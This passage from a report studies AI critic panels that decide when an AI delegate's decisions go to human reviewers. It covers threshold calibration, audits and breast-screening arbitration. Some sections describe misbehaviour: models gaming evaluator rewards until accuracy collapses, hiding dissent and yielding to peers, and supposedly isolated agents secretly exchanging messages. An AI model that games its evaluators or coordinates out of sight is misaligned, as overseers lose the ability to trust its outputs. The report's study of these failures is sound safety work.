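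The size of the split was more useful. Of the 600 programs Shu began with, 98 divided the panel four to three. The blind majority was wrong on 35% of those and 15% of the rest, so escalating only the 98 would catch about a third of the errors, twice as many as escalating 98 at random. After two exchanges, none of the 291 programs still divided the panel four to three.

Shu then tested what had caused the convergence, using 280 programs and several versions of the second vote.

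| What the models saw before voting again | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|
| First vote, blind | 43% |
| Only a request to take a second look | 84% |
| Random verdicts presented as their peers' | 78% |
| Their peers' real verdicts, without reasons | 90% |
| Their peers' real verdicts with reasons | 94% |

Persuasive arguments explain little of the change, since adding the reasons raised unanimity by only about 4 points. Most of the convergence happened even when the models saw no other verdicts. Shu's controls do not explain why a second look had this effect, but they suggest that keeping critics apart is not enough to preserve their disagreement. The insurer should therefore calculate the disagreement score from each critic's first verdict.

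The 291 programs were easier than average. Shu had to exclude the other 309 because at least one model gave an unreadable verdict, which happened most often on contested programs. One model caused most of these failures. Without it, the result was similar, with unanimity rising from 55% to 95% after one exchange. A smaller test in mathematics also had a similar result, with unanimous errors rising from 1 to 7 among 141 problems.

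A model that changes its answer may retain the reason for its first one. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Answering requires the intermediate fact "Spain", which nobody states. Scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the researchers decoded the model's internal activations as it answered again.

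After switching to the wrong answer, three of the four models still represented the original intermediate fact much more strongly than an unrelated one. This does not establish what a model believes, and most buyers cannot inspect a commercial model's activations, so saving each critic's first verdict is simpler. If critics must vote again, letting them see their own first answer may also help. When Ni and Zou hid it, one small model's rate of yielding rose from 8% to 89%.

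### When discussion helps

Critics may need to exchange information if each has seen only part of the case, for example if one has the policy and another has the airline's records. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of when discussion can correct a wrong majority.

In their model, an agent that disagrees with the majority hides its view with probability *c*. An agent that hides its view then adopts the majority's answer as its own with probability *a*. Agents that see dissent may reconsider, and *γ* measures how strongly reconsidering favours the right answer. When nearly everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the share of agents who privately hold the right answer by about

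1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ.

The right answer spreads if this factor is above 1, which requires c to be below γ / (γ + a). Otherwise, a correct minority dies out. If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the right answer spreads only if agents hide their dissent less than about 55% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues tested this with nine language models on a task in which the agents had to pool their clues. They compared each agent's public answer with the answer it gave separately when told that nobody would see it. Discussion helped less the further the rate of withholding rose above the calculated limit. Agents withheld less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion.

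Switching off step-by-step reasoning made discussion more useful, because agents that reasoned were more likely to adopt the majority's answer privately as well. This seems to conflict with Hussain and Nielbo's result, but their gain appeared only where a model could work out the answer alone, and many agents in the clue task lacked the evidence to do so.

An insurer can get both benefits by recording the critics' blind verdicts before letting them discuss the claim. It uses the blind verdicts to decide whether the claim goes to a person, and can give the reviewer evidence from the discussion. The insurer should not cancel an escalation just because the critics agree after discussion.

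### Training a delegate to please the panel

Blind verdicts do not help if the delegate has learned what all the critics like. Suppose each critic can only approve or reject, and training rewards the delegate for the share that approve. The delegate earns the highest reward when every critic approves, which also produces the lowest possible disagreement score. Training then pushes the delegate towards outputs that will not be sent to human review, whether or not they are right.

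With numerical scores, the effect depends on which errors the critics share. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) divide each critic's score into the output's true quality, an error shared by all critics, and an error specific to that critic. They prove that the scores alone cannot reveal the shared error, just as the spread of the payment estimates could not reveal their shared bias. A delegate that writes many outputs and keeps the one with the highest average score tends to pick one that the critics overrate, as in the best-of-n tests described earlier. Adding critics averages out only their individual errors.

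Selection alone need not make outputs worse. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a checker whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality selected the highest-scoring of 4,096 candidates, and achieved about half the improvement that a perfect checker would have. But the simulation assumed that the correlation stayed the same throughout the search. Training changes which outputs the delegate produces, and the critics may misjudge the new ones, as the reward models in *Helping or Herding?* did.

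### Four evaluators and school mathematics

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the GSM8K problems using only the approval of AI evaluators. For each problem, the model wrote six solutions. An evaluator received the problem and a solution with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes", and training made solutions with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

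When the model was trained with itself as the evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a version trained on the true answers. When training continued much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The evaluator was still approving the solutions, although they had become formulaic and unrelated to the problems.

Rentschler and Roberts then used four evaluators: the model itself, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. Each scored the solution separately, and the reward was the average of the logarithms of the four scores. This average heavily penalises a single low score. If three evaluators give a solution 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is lower than if all four give it 50%.

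The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but the outcome was the same. After an initial improvement, accuracy on GSM8K fell while the average reward kept rising. The model had found patterns of faulty reasoning that most evaluators approved.

This is direct evidence that optimisation can find errors shared by several models. It does not show how many of the wrong solutions an escalation rule would have missed, because Rentschler and Roberts did not report a disagreement score. The evaluators were also small, and one was the model in training. A panel of stronger, separate models might have taken longer to fool.

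Giving the evaluator a few correct answers helped more than adding evaluators. When the evaluator saw the right answer on 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable through the longer training. With 1%, it declined only slightly. School mathematics problems have definite answers, so an insurer might need more labelled claims to get the same protection, particularly where its own experts disagree.

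Keeping the critics that decide on escalation separate from those used in training should also help, but only with errors the two groups do not share. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends testing whether outputs that exploit one evaluator also fool others, and measuring the quality of the work as well as the panel's agreement. If the insurer uses a stronger model in place of true answers for this test, that model's mistakes will distort the results. Afrin and Shihab show that these mistakes look exactly like an error shared by all the critics, and suggest comparing answers from two sources that fail in different ways, such as a program and a model.

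### Delegates beyond present systems

All of these experiments used tasks with known answers, and none involved a delegate that outperforms every available critic and human reviewer. The arithmetic of the capability gap would still apply to such a delegate, and so would the proof that shared errors cannot be detected from scores. But these experiments did not measure how often critics would share its errors, so any estimate rests on argument.

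*Proof-Carrying Cognition* argues that human raters, reward models and AI judges all fail if a system is optimised against them hard enough, and that checks are reliable only where formal rules settle the answer, as in proofs, running programs and games. The GSM8K result fits this pessimistic view but is far from establishing it for all critics, and occasional true answers largely prevented the failure there. The optimistic view depends on critics continuing to find errors that they could not have avoided themselves. *Hard2Verify* supports this only for models checking their own work.

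A more capable delegate would also make the method harder to test. Measuring recall requires knowing which decisions were wrong, including those on which all the systems agreed. If no reviewer can determine that, the insurer can count disagreements but cannot tell how many errors they reveal.

Separate verdicts also require that the systems do not coordinate. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. An organisation that relies on independent critics therefore needs to verify that they are isolated.

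## How should the threshold be set, and can it come with a guarantee?

An insurer that has chosen its critics and kept them apart must then decide how much disagreement justifies human review. The threshold depends on what an error costs and how many hours the reviewers have.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose the delegate is wrong with probability *p* on claims with a given disagreement score. A wrong decision causes a loss *L*, a reviewer corrects it with probability *h*, and a review costs *c*. Without review, the expected loss on such a claim is p × L. With review, it is c + p × (1 − h) × L, because the reviewer misses some errors. Review is therefore worthwhile when

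p × L × h > c, or p > c / (L × h).

If reviewers sometimes overturn correct decisions, the expected harm from that counts against sending a decision to review. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) traces the idea of setting a threshold on expected loss to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can decline to answer.

In the example of 1,000 claims, a review takes six minutes, which costs £4 if reviewers earn £40 an hour. If a wrong decision costs £50 and reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see, the insurer should escalate when p is above 4 / (50 × 0.8) = 10%. The delegate was wrong on 4.7% of claims with a score of 0, 21% with a score of 1 and 73% with a score of 2. The insurer should therefore escalate every claim with a score of 1 or more.

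The rule uses the probability of error at each score, not the precision of the whole queue. The queue's precision of 40% is an average over the claims with scores of 1 and 2, and an average can be good even when the claims at one score are not worth reviewing.

Suppose the same delegate decides whether to fly badly injured travellers to a better hospital. A wrong refusal could kill someone, and the insurer puts the loss at £2 million. A review takes an hour and costs £40. With the same 80% chance of correction, the threshold error probability is 40 / (2,000,000 × 0.8), or 1 in 40,000. If the delegate is wrong on 1 in 1,000 evacuations even when every critic agrees, each review prevents an expected loss of £1,600, so every evacuation decision should go to a person, whatever its disagreement score.

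A single threshold for both kinds of decision would be a mistake. At 10%, the insurer would not review an evacuation with a 9% chance of error, accepting an avoidable expected loss of £144,000 to save £40. At 1 in 40,000, it would review every routine claim, including the 850 unanimous ones. Reviewing those 850 would cost £3,400 and prevent £1,600 of losses. A threshold of 1% would be wrong for both, because the insurer would still review every routine claim but would not review the unanimous evacuations.

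### A fixed number of hours

The cost rule assumes that the insurer can always buy another hour of review. If it can't, the insurer should rank cases by how much loss an hour of review would prevent in each.

| Case | Review time | Loss prevented per review | Loss prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation, critics agree | 60 minutes | £1,600 | £1,600 |
| Claim with a score of 2 | 6 minutes | £29 | £291 |
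| Claim with a score of 1 | 6 minutes | £8.40 | £84 |
| Claim with a score of 0 | 6 minutes | £1.90 | £19 |

Suppose the reviewers have ten hours for the 1,000 claims and three evacuations. Reviewing the evacuations takes three hours, and reviewing the 55 claims with a score of 2 takes five and a half. The remaining hour and a half is enough for only 15 of the 95 claims with a score of 1. With a fourth evacuation to review, they would have time for only 5.

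The threshold then depends on the workload as well as the case. If cases arrive throughout the day, the insurer can't rank them all at once, so it has to set a threshold based on the mix it expects and adjust it as the queue grows or shrinks. It also needs to estimate how many cases it will escalate before it starts. The frequent Autopilot alerts described earlier came from a threshold tested on an unrealistic mix of driving.

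### Calibrating a threshold

The insurer may instead want to promise that at most 5% of the decisions nobody reviews are wrong. To find a threshold that meets this limit, it needs a *calibration set*, a sample of claims for which it knows both the disagreement score and the right decision.

The insurer starts with a strict threshold that accepts only the claims with the least disagreement and escalates the rest. It counts the errors among the accepted claims, then loosens the threshold and counts again. Because a low count may be luck, it compares the target error rate with an upper limit on the true rate instead of with the observed rate. The 90% upper limit is the highest true error rate at which a count this low would still occur at least 10% of the time. The figures below are invented for a calibration set of 500 claims and a score with many possible values.

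| Claims accepted | Wrong among them | Observed error rate | 90% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 2.3% |
| 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 300 | 7 | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| 400 | 16 | 4.0% | 5.6% |

The insurer stops at the first threshold that fails and uses the one before it, which here accepts 300 of the 500 claims. The last threshold has an observed error rate of 4%, but its true rate could easily be above 5%.

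Trying many thresholds and keeping the loosest one that passes would raise the chance of choosing a threshold that is too loose. The fixed order prevents this. The insurer can end up with a threshold that is too loose only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 10% of the time.

Some targets are out of reach without many escalations. If the delegate is wrong on a share μ of all claims and the insurer escalates a share *A*, the escalated claims contain at most A of the errors. The accepted claims may contain at most α × (1 − A), where α is the target. So μ can be at most A + α × (1 − A), which gives

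A ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

Kotte uses this limit as a check before any calibration. With an error rate of 10% and a target of 2%, the insurer must escalate at least 8.2% of claims, even if its score ranks every error above every correct decision. In the example of 1,000 claims, 4.7% of the unanimous decisions are wrong, so a threshold on the number of dissenting critics can meet a 2% target only by escalating everything.

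### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applied this kind of calibration to AI judges that predict which of two answers people would prefer. The target was agreement with the human choice, or with the majority choice when several people had judged the same pair.

Their confidence measure, *simulated annotators*, is based on disagreement. The judge model answers the same question five times, each time after reading five example preferences that represent a different annotator. Confidence is the favoured answer's average probability across the five runs, so it is low when the simulated annotators split.

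When GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, this confidence had an AUROC of 0.72 for predicting whether GPT-4 agreed with people, compared with 0.64 for the model's own probability. But simulated annotators whose examples had random labels still scored 0.71, so most of the gain seems to come from varying the prompt rather than from imitating particular people.

Jung and colleagues then arranged three judges in a *cascade*. Mistral-7B, the cheapest, judged each case first. If its confidence was below its threshold, the case went to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4. If none of the three was confident enough, the case remained undecided, and an insurer would send it to a person. Each judge had its own calibrated threshold and was allotted a third of the allowed 10% chance that the guarantee would fail, so the guarantee covered the whole cascade.

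On a subset of Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, GPT-4 judged every case and agreed with people on 77.8% of them. The cascade decided 79.1% of cases, agreed with people on over 80% of those, and would have sent the rest to a person. The two cheaper models made 88.1% of the cascade's decisions.

With a stricter target of 85%, the cascade decided a smaller share of cases, 63.2%. It met this target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data, consistent with the 10% allowance. When Jung and colleagues chose GPT-4's threshold from the observed error rate, without an upper limit, GPT-4 met the target in only 54.4% of splits.

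These judges are now several generations old, but the procedure works for any model that supplies a confidence score. An insurer could replace that score with a disagreement score from separate critics. The guarantee would still hold, and better critics would mean fewer escalations.

### Extensions and failures

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a step before human review. When the judge is uncertain about a factual answer, it first looks for evidence, and it flags the case for human review only if it is still uncertain. The method still guarantees a limit on the error rate among the answers it accepts.

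Calibration is harder when judges have more options. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked judges to pick the best of ten answers instead of two. With a target of 81%, one-stage methods met it in 48% to 79% of runs, rather than the 90% they should have. The paper also tested a two-stage method, which first makes a shortlist that should contain the human choice 90% of the time, then either picks from it or abstains. This method met the target in 90% to 97% of runs. Its overall guarantee depends on a further assumption about how the two stages interact, which the tests support but the paper does not prove.

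*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) poses a more direct challenge. It tested simulated annotators with newer judges and only two options. The target was 85% agreement, again in at least 90% of runs. A cascade of Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS models succeeded on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, but reached 85% agreement in only 73.6% of runs on summaries and 46.9% on HH-RLHF, a set of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. A second cascade fell short on all four datasets, reaching 85% agreement in only 37.0% of runs on HH-RLHF. Training a small network to rank the cases by confidence helped everywhere, but the better cascade still reached 85% agreement in only 51.6% of runs on HH-RLHF.

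The two papers, which share authors, both attribute the broken guarantee to higher confidence not reliably meaning better agreement with people. This explanation seems incomplete because, as Kotte notes, testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure is valid even if the confidence ranks cases badly. A poor ranking should make the method accept fewer cases without breaking the guarantee.

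Chance may explain some of the shortfall, since a run counts as a failure if agreement on its test cases happens to fall just below 85%. But in Jin and colleagues' tests, cascades that used the judges' own probabilities missed the target on HH-RLHF in every run, which chance can't explain. The experiment may have departed from the theorem's conditions. Even if an insurer has a proof, it should test its chosen threshold on labelled claims it did not use for calibration.

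Cascades also suffer from shared errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes work by Rao and Callison-Burch in which three cheap language models repeated nearly all the errors that a judge called JEV made most confidently. A cascade that started with JEV saved money but was barely more accurate than the best single judge.

### What the guarantee assumes

The calibration claims and the future claims must be like random draws from the same pool. Jung and colleagues tested a mild departure from this condition by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and evaluating on answers from others.

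| Target agreement | Cases left undecided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 100% |
| 75% | 8.6% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 27.9% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 44.6% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 68.2% | 90.7% |

The guarantee held, though both groups of answers came from the same platform. The table also shows how quickly the human workload grows as the target rises.

Larger changes break the guarantee. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another where the model's error rate was above the target. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. A monitor given the true error on every case correctly certified none of the 16, but an insurer would have to review every case to get that information.

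Refusing to act may be the only safe response to a large change. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested risk-control methods on 16 sequences of medical and mathematics questions, arranged to be as hard as possible for the methods. A standard calibrated method exceeded its risk limit on four sequences and the paper's own method on none, but both declined to answer any questions on nine. The tests relied on a program that could check every answer, and insurers usually lack one.

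*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives a limit on the damage. If 5% of new claims are of a kind absent from the calibration set and the rest are unchanged, the share of all decisions that are both wrong and unreviewed can rise by at most 5 percentage points. To use this limit, the insurer has to know how many claims are of an unfamiliar kind, and disagreement may not reveal them because the critics may agree on them. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests tracking the thresholds over time and recalibrating when they drift, which takes little computation but requires fresh labels.

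Like a change in the claims, a new version of the delegate or of any critic makes the old calibration set out of date, and so does training the delegate to satisfy the critics. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If the people who labelled the calibration claims misread a clause in the same way as the models, calibration counts the models' errors as correct decisions.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to the average error rate. An error rate of 5% among accepted claims could mean 4% on ordinary claims and 54% on the one in fifty that involve a rare policy. The average also counts a wrongly refused evacuation the same as a £50 mistake, so the insurer needs to calibrate the threshold separately for kinds of decisions whose errors differ greatly in seriousness.

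### Auditing unanimous decisions

Calibration describes past claims. The insurer's only direct way to measure how often the systems are now unanimously wrong is to have reviewers check a random sample of the claims on which the systems agree.

If unanimous decisions are wrong at a rate *r*, the chance that *n* random audits find no error is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After n audits with no errors, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. For 300 audits, this upper limit is about 1%. One error among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

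Audits find common errors quickly. In the example of 1,000 claims, auditing 60 randomly chosen unanimous decisions would take about six hours and have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 40 errors.

For rare disasters, however, the insurer can't justify skipping review by pointing to a clean record. Reviewing unanimous evacuation decisions stops being worthwhile only when fewer than 1 in 40,000 are wrong, and showing that would take 120,000 audits with no errors found. At an hour each, that is more than 60 years of full-time work for one reviewer, and the insurer may handle only a few hundred evacuations a year.

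These limits assume that auditors recognise every error. If they catch only 80% of errors, the limit after 300 clean audits rises from 1% to 1.25%. If auditors miss the same errors as the models, no number of audits will reveal those errors.

Audits compete with escalations for reviewer time. Reviewing a unanimous routine claim prevents only £19 of losses an hour, so the insurer would never audit one if it relied only on the ranking by loss prevented. It has to set hours aside for audits because they are valuable for the information they provide. The results can also go into the next calibration set.

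### Choosing what to ask a reviewer

A human reviewer does not have to redo the whole case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied which parts of a decision to give to a person after an AI system has assessed every part. They used 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence. They aimed to predict the average score that human reviewers gave each paper.

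For a single aspect, their rule calculates

value of asking = β² × V.

*V* is the variation in human judgments that the AI scores cannot predict, and *β* measures how strongly that remaining variation predicts the final score. An aspect is worth asking about only if both are large.

With GPT-5-mini as the AI system, predictions from its scores alone were off by about 0.70 points on average. Adding human judgments on the three aspects the rule chose reduced the average error to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 from human judgments on all ten aspects.

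Sending people the aspects on which the AI and human scores seemed likely to differ most did much worse than the rule. With two aspects, its average error was 0.08 to 0.14 points higher. The size of a disagreement is a poor guide to what needs review when the disagreement is predictable. If an insurer's delegate always estimates payments 10% too low, it will disagree with every reviewer, but the insurer can correct this without asking anyone. Tan and colleagues studied disagreement between AI and people, not among AI systems, but a critic with a constant bias would waste reviewers' time in the same way.

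The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: evidence, originality and significance. A fixed list worked equally well, so adapting the choice to each case brought no benefit in this test. Tan and colleagues say the results are probably optimistic because a language model extracted the human judgments from existing reviews, rather than reviewers supplying them during the test.

The rule never selected ethics for human assessment, because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it and the recorded ethics scores hardly varied. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend that people always assess such aspects. They also recommend full human review of a random fraction of cases, since errors in unchecked aspects could otherwise go unnoticed.

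### An escalation rate in practice

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, report how often a three-model panel escalated its verdicts. They inserted 357 errors into 30 scientific papers and gave the papers to twelve AI reviewers. The panel, made up of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then judged whether each review had found each error. If the panel was unsure or its vote was ambiguous, one Anthropic model judged again with the whole paper in view. No person was involved at this step.

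The panel was unanimous on 93.5% of 4,084 verdicts, so a rule based on votes alone would have sent at most 6.5% to the fuller check. In fact 34.9% were sent, so at least four-fifths of the escalations were unanimous verdicts with low confidence.

The fuller check confirmed 92.3% of the escalated verdicts, so it took about 13 checks to change one. The changes affected 2.7% of all verdicts. That many checks may be acceptable when the second reviewer is a model, but a person would have had to read more than 1,400 cases to change about 110 verdicts.

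The confirmation rate doesn't measure accuracy, because the model that made the fuller check had already voted on the panel and could repeat its own mistake. Zubeldia and colleagues compared the pipeline with a human annotator on only one paper, so the error rate among the 65.1% of verdicts that skipped the fuller check is largely unmeasured.

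## What do human reviewers find in the flagged cases, and how well do they handle them?

The cost rule in the previous section used a fixed probability that a reviewer would correct an error. In practice, that probability depends on why the systems disagreed and on how many of the other flagged cases are false alarms.

### Four kinds of flagged case

Suppose four claims reach the insurer's reviewer on the same morning.

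| Why the systems disagreed | Example | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate erred | The delegate read 03/05 as 5 March instead of 3 May and refused the claim as late | Overturn the decision |
| A critic erred | The delegate rightly paid for a cancelled flight, but a critic applied an exclusion that the insurer has withdrawn | Confirm the decision |
| The facts are insufficient | The customer says she checked in a suitcase, and the airline says she did not | Ask for the baggage receipt |
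| Informed people disagree | A customer cancelled a trip to nurse a dying friend who had shared her home for forty years, and the policy covers only "close family" | Choose which standard applies |

Flagging the last claim is useful even though neither system made a mistake. Without the flag, the delegate would settle a question of values for every similar customer, and nobody at the insurer would know there was a choice. But the reviewer's decision does not show that the delegate was wrong, because an equally competent reviewer might have decided the other way.

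Claims on which informed people would disagree distort the measures used so far. Suppose that, of the 150 escalated claims in the earlier example, 45 are clear errors by the delegate, 75 are clear false alarms and 30 are claims of this kind. With the same committee and the same claims, a reviewer who sides with the delegate on all 30 records a precision of 45 / 150 = 30%, while one who sides against it on all 30 records 75 / 150 = 50%.

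A single reviewer gives only one verdict, so in the records the dying-friend claim looks like an ordinary error or false alarm. To find out how many claims are like it, the insurer has to have two reviewers judge some claims separately.

### Do models disagree where people do?

Escalation brings value questions to a person only if the models disagree about them. The evidence described earlier was discouraging. A content-moderation model's confidence did not predict which comments people would disagree about, and people disagreed on most of the items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong.

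*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of disagreement. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 language models graded the same 15 exam essays from 0 to 10. All the graders had the question, the official answer and the official grading rules.

The examiners agreed fairly well on 12 of the 15 essays. The other three reached the right conclusion in a company-law case without citing the section that decides it. The rules give a right conclusion 0 to 1 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 to 8 if it is good, but they do not cover this omission. The table shows the scores for these essays and for the essay on which three leading models differed most.

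| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Contested 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Contested 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Largest gap between models | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

The three models scored the first and third contested essays within half a point of one another, closer than on any of the other 13 essays. If an exam board had escalated essays in order of the gap between the models' scores, largest first, it would have escalated those two last and started with an essay on which the examiners nearly agreed.

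A larger committee would have done only slightly better. Of the 26 models, 22 gave the contested essays an average of at least 5, close to the two lenient examiners' scores. Three averaged between 4.5 and 5, and none consistently matched examiner A's scores. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, came closest, giving two of the contested essays 1 point or less. Its disagreement with the other models would have been useful there, but its scores on the other essays were erratic, so it would also have caused false alarms.

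Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that developers usually choose AI judges by how well they agree with a panel of people. This method favours judges that follow the majority and would probably exclude one that shared examiner A's view. An insurer that selects critics by their accuracy on past claims does the same if its records contain only the decision that prevailed.

Three essays on one exam question are weak evidence. Examiner A may also be strict, having given the lowest average of the three examiners on the other 12 essays too. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that when a committee agrees, people would too.

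When experts disagree, the outcome depends on who reviews the case. De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski (2022), in *Doubting AI Predictions*, tried to predict which expert would disagree with an AI system, so that the person responsible could ask that expert for a second opinion. Their data came from six physicians who each judged the quality of 98 medical images of the cervix. For 66% of the images, at least two physicians disagreed.

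The first method trained a separate model to imitate each physician. The second trained a single model on all the judgments, then calculated how its prediction would change if one physician's judgments counted slightly more. For 72% of the images that divided the physicians, the second method picked a physician who disagreed with the AI, compared with 64% for the first. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test whether consulting that physician improved decisions.

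### When two readers of a mammogram disagree

Breast screening offers better evidence on how well reviewers perform, because later diagnoses often show who was right. In Britain, two people read each woman's mammogram (a breast X-ray) and decide whether to call her back for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where other readers make the final decision. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want to call the woman back. Doctors refer to calling a woman back as "recall", but this report uses that word only in the sense given earlier.

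In the studies below, an AI system replaces one of the readers or checks their work, so the disagreement is between a human and an AI, not between two AI systems. The arbitrators' task is still much like that of the insurer's reviewers, because they have to find a few important cases among many false alarms.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres to compare the original two readers with the first reader paired with an AI system made by Google. In both arrangements, pairs drawn from 22 readers arbitrated cases as they would at work, but their decisions did not affect the women's care.

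After arbitration, the two arrangements performed almost equally. With the AI, 49.2% of the women with cancer were called back, compared with 48.0% with two human readers. These percentages are low because they are based on every cancer found within 39 months, including many that the original screening had missed. Of all the women, 3.9% were called back with the AI and 4.2% without it.

Replacing the second reader halved ordinary readings but raised arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose by 142%. Warren and colleagues estimated an overall saving in reading time of 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, but their totals give about 34% under that assumption. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a larger calculation from past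 readings, with a saving of 32% and a 60% rise in arbitration readings.

### Which AI flags did the arbitrators dismiss?

The AI flagged many cancers that the original readers had missed, but the arbitrators dismissed most of these flags. The table's counts of flagged cancers are calculated from percentages reported by Warren and colleagues.

| Women the AI flagged | Number flagged | Flags dismissed | Share dismissed |
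|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screening | about 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Cancer found later | about 105 | 80 | 76% |
| No cancer found | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

The arbitrators rarely dismissed a flag on a cancer that the original screening had found. When the original screening had missed the cancer, they dismissed the flag about as often as they did for women without cancer. The AI could have helped most with these missed cancers, but arbitration removed most of that benefit.

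This does not mean that the arbitrators were careless. Independent experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women with cancer whose flags the arbitrators dismissed. In 36 of those 84 cases, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the evidence it offered was mistaken. In another 20, it had marked the cancer but also other areas. Some of the cancers found three years later may not have been visible at the time.

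The arbitrators could also compare new mammograms with earlier ones, which the AI could not do. About three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms. A suspicious area that has looked the same for years is less worrying, so an earlier image can be a good reason to dismiss a flag, even if it turns out to be misleading. In a survey after the study, 12 of 21 arbitrators said they considered the AI unreliable in cases with earlier images.

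For an insurer, a critic's objection needs evidence that a reviewer can check. If a critic correctly objects to a refusal but cites the wrong clause, the reviewer will probably dismiss the objection. Counting the mistaken refusal as escalated would then raise the rule's recall without lowering the residual error.

Only 584 of the 8,732 arbitrations across both arrangements, about one in 15, involved a woman with cancer. Warren and colleagues describe finding these cases among so many others as very challenging.

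### Flags in live screening

Two studies used AI flags in the care of real patients. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a study in Aberdeen. Two people read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If they decided not to call the woman back but the AI disagreed, two or three people looked at the mammogram again.

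The alert came sooner in the German PRAIM study, described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). A radiologist first read the mammogram without help. If the radiologist saw nothing suspicious but the AI rated the image highly suspicious, the software marked the area and prompted a second look.

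| | GEMINI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened with AI | 10,889 | 260,739 |
| Flags shown | 1,345 (12.4%) | 2,233 (0.9%) |
| Flags that led to a callback | 55 | 541 |
| Flags that led to a cancer diagnosis | 11 | 204 |
| Flags per cancer | 122 | 11 |
| Cancers from flags, per 1,000 women | 1.0 | 0.8 |

GEMINI's reviewers had to examine about eleven times as many flags per cancer as PRAIM's. Part of the difference comes from timing, because GEMINI's flags appeared only after the whole ordinary process had cleared the woman, while in PRAIM the other radiologist might have caught some of the 204 cancers without the flag. The two studies also used different software and thresholds, so the table does not isolate the effect of showing fewer flags.

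GEMINI's reviewers spent 30 seconds or less on 848 of the 1,345 flagged cases, and called back 7 of those women, 3 of whom had cancer. They spent between one and five minutes on 130 cases and called back 24 women, 4 of whom had cancer. The reviewers may have sensibly spent little time on obvious false alarms and more on doubtful cases, but they could also have sometimes dismissed a cancer too quickly.

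In 54% of their dismissals, the reviewers reported no notable change from earlier images, and in 30% they reported that the marked area looked benign. De Vries and colleagues do not yet have the three-year follow-up needed to determine how many of the 1,290 women who were not called back had cancer. PRAIM's radiologists rejected 1,156 of the alerts, and the number of cancers among those is also unknown.

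Four of GEMINI's 11 extra cancers had already gone to arbitration in the ordinary process because human readers disagreed, and the arbitrators decided against a callback. A reviewer can therefore reach a different decision on the same evidence when seeing it again with an AI's flag.

### What the largest trials measured

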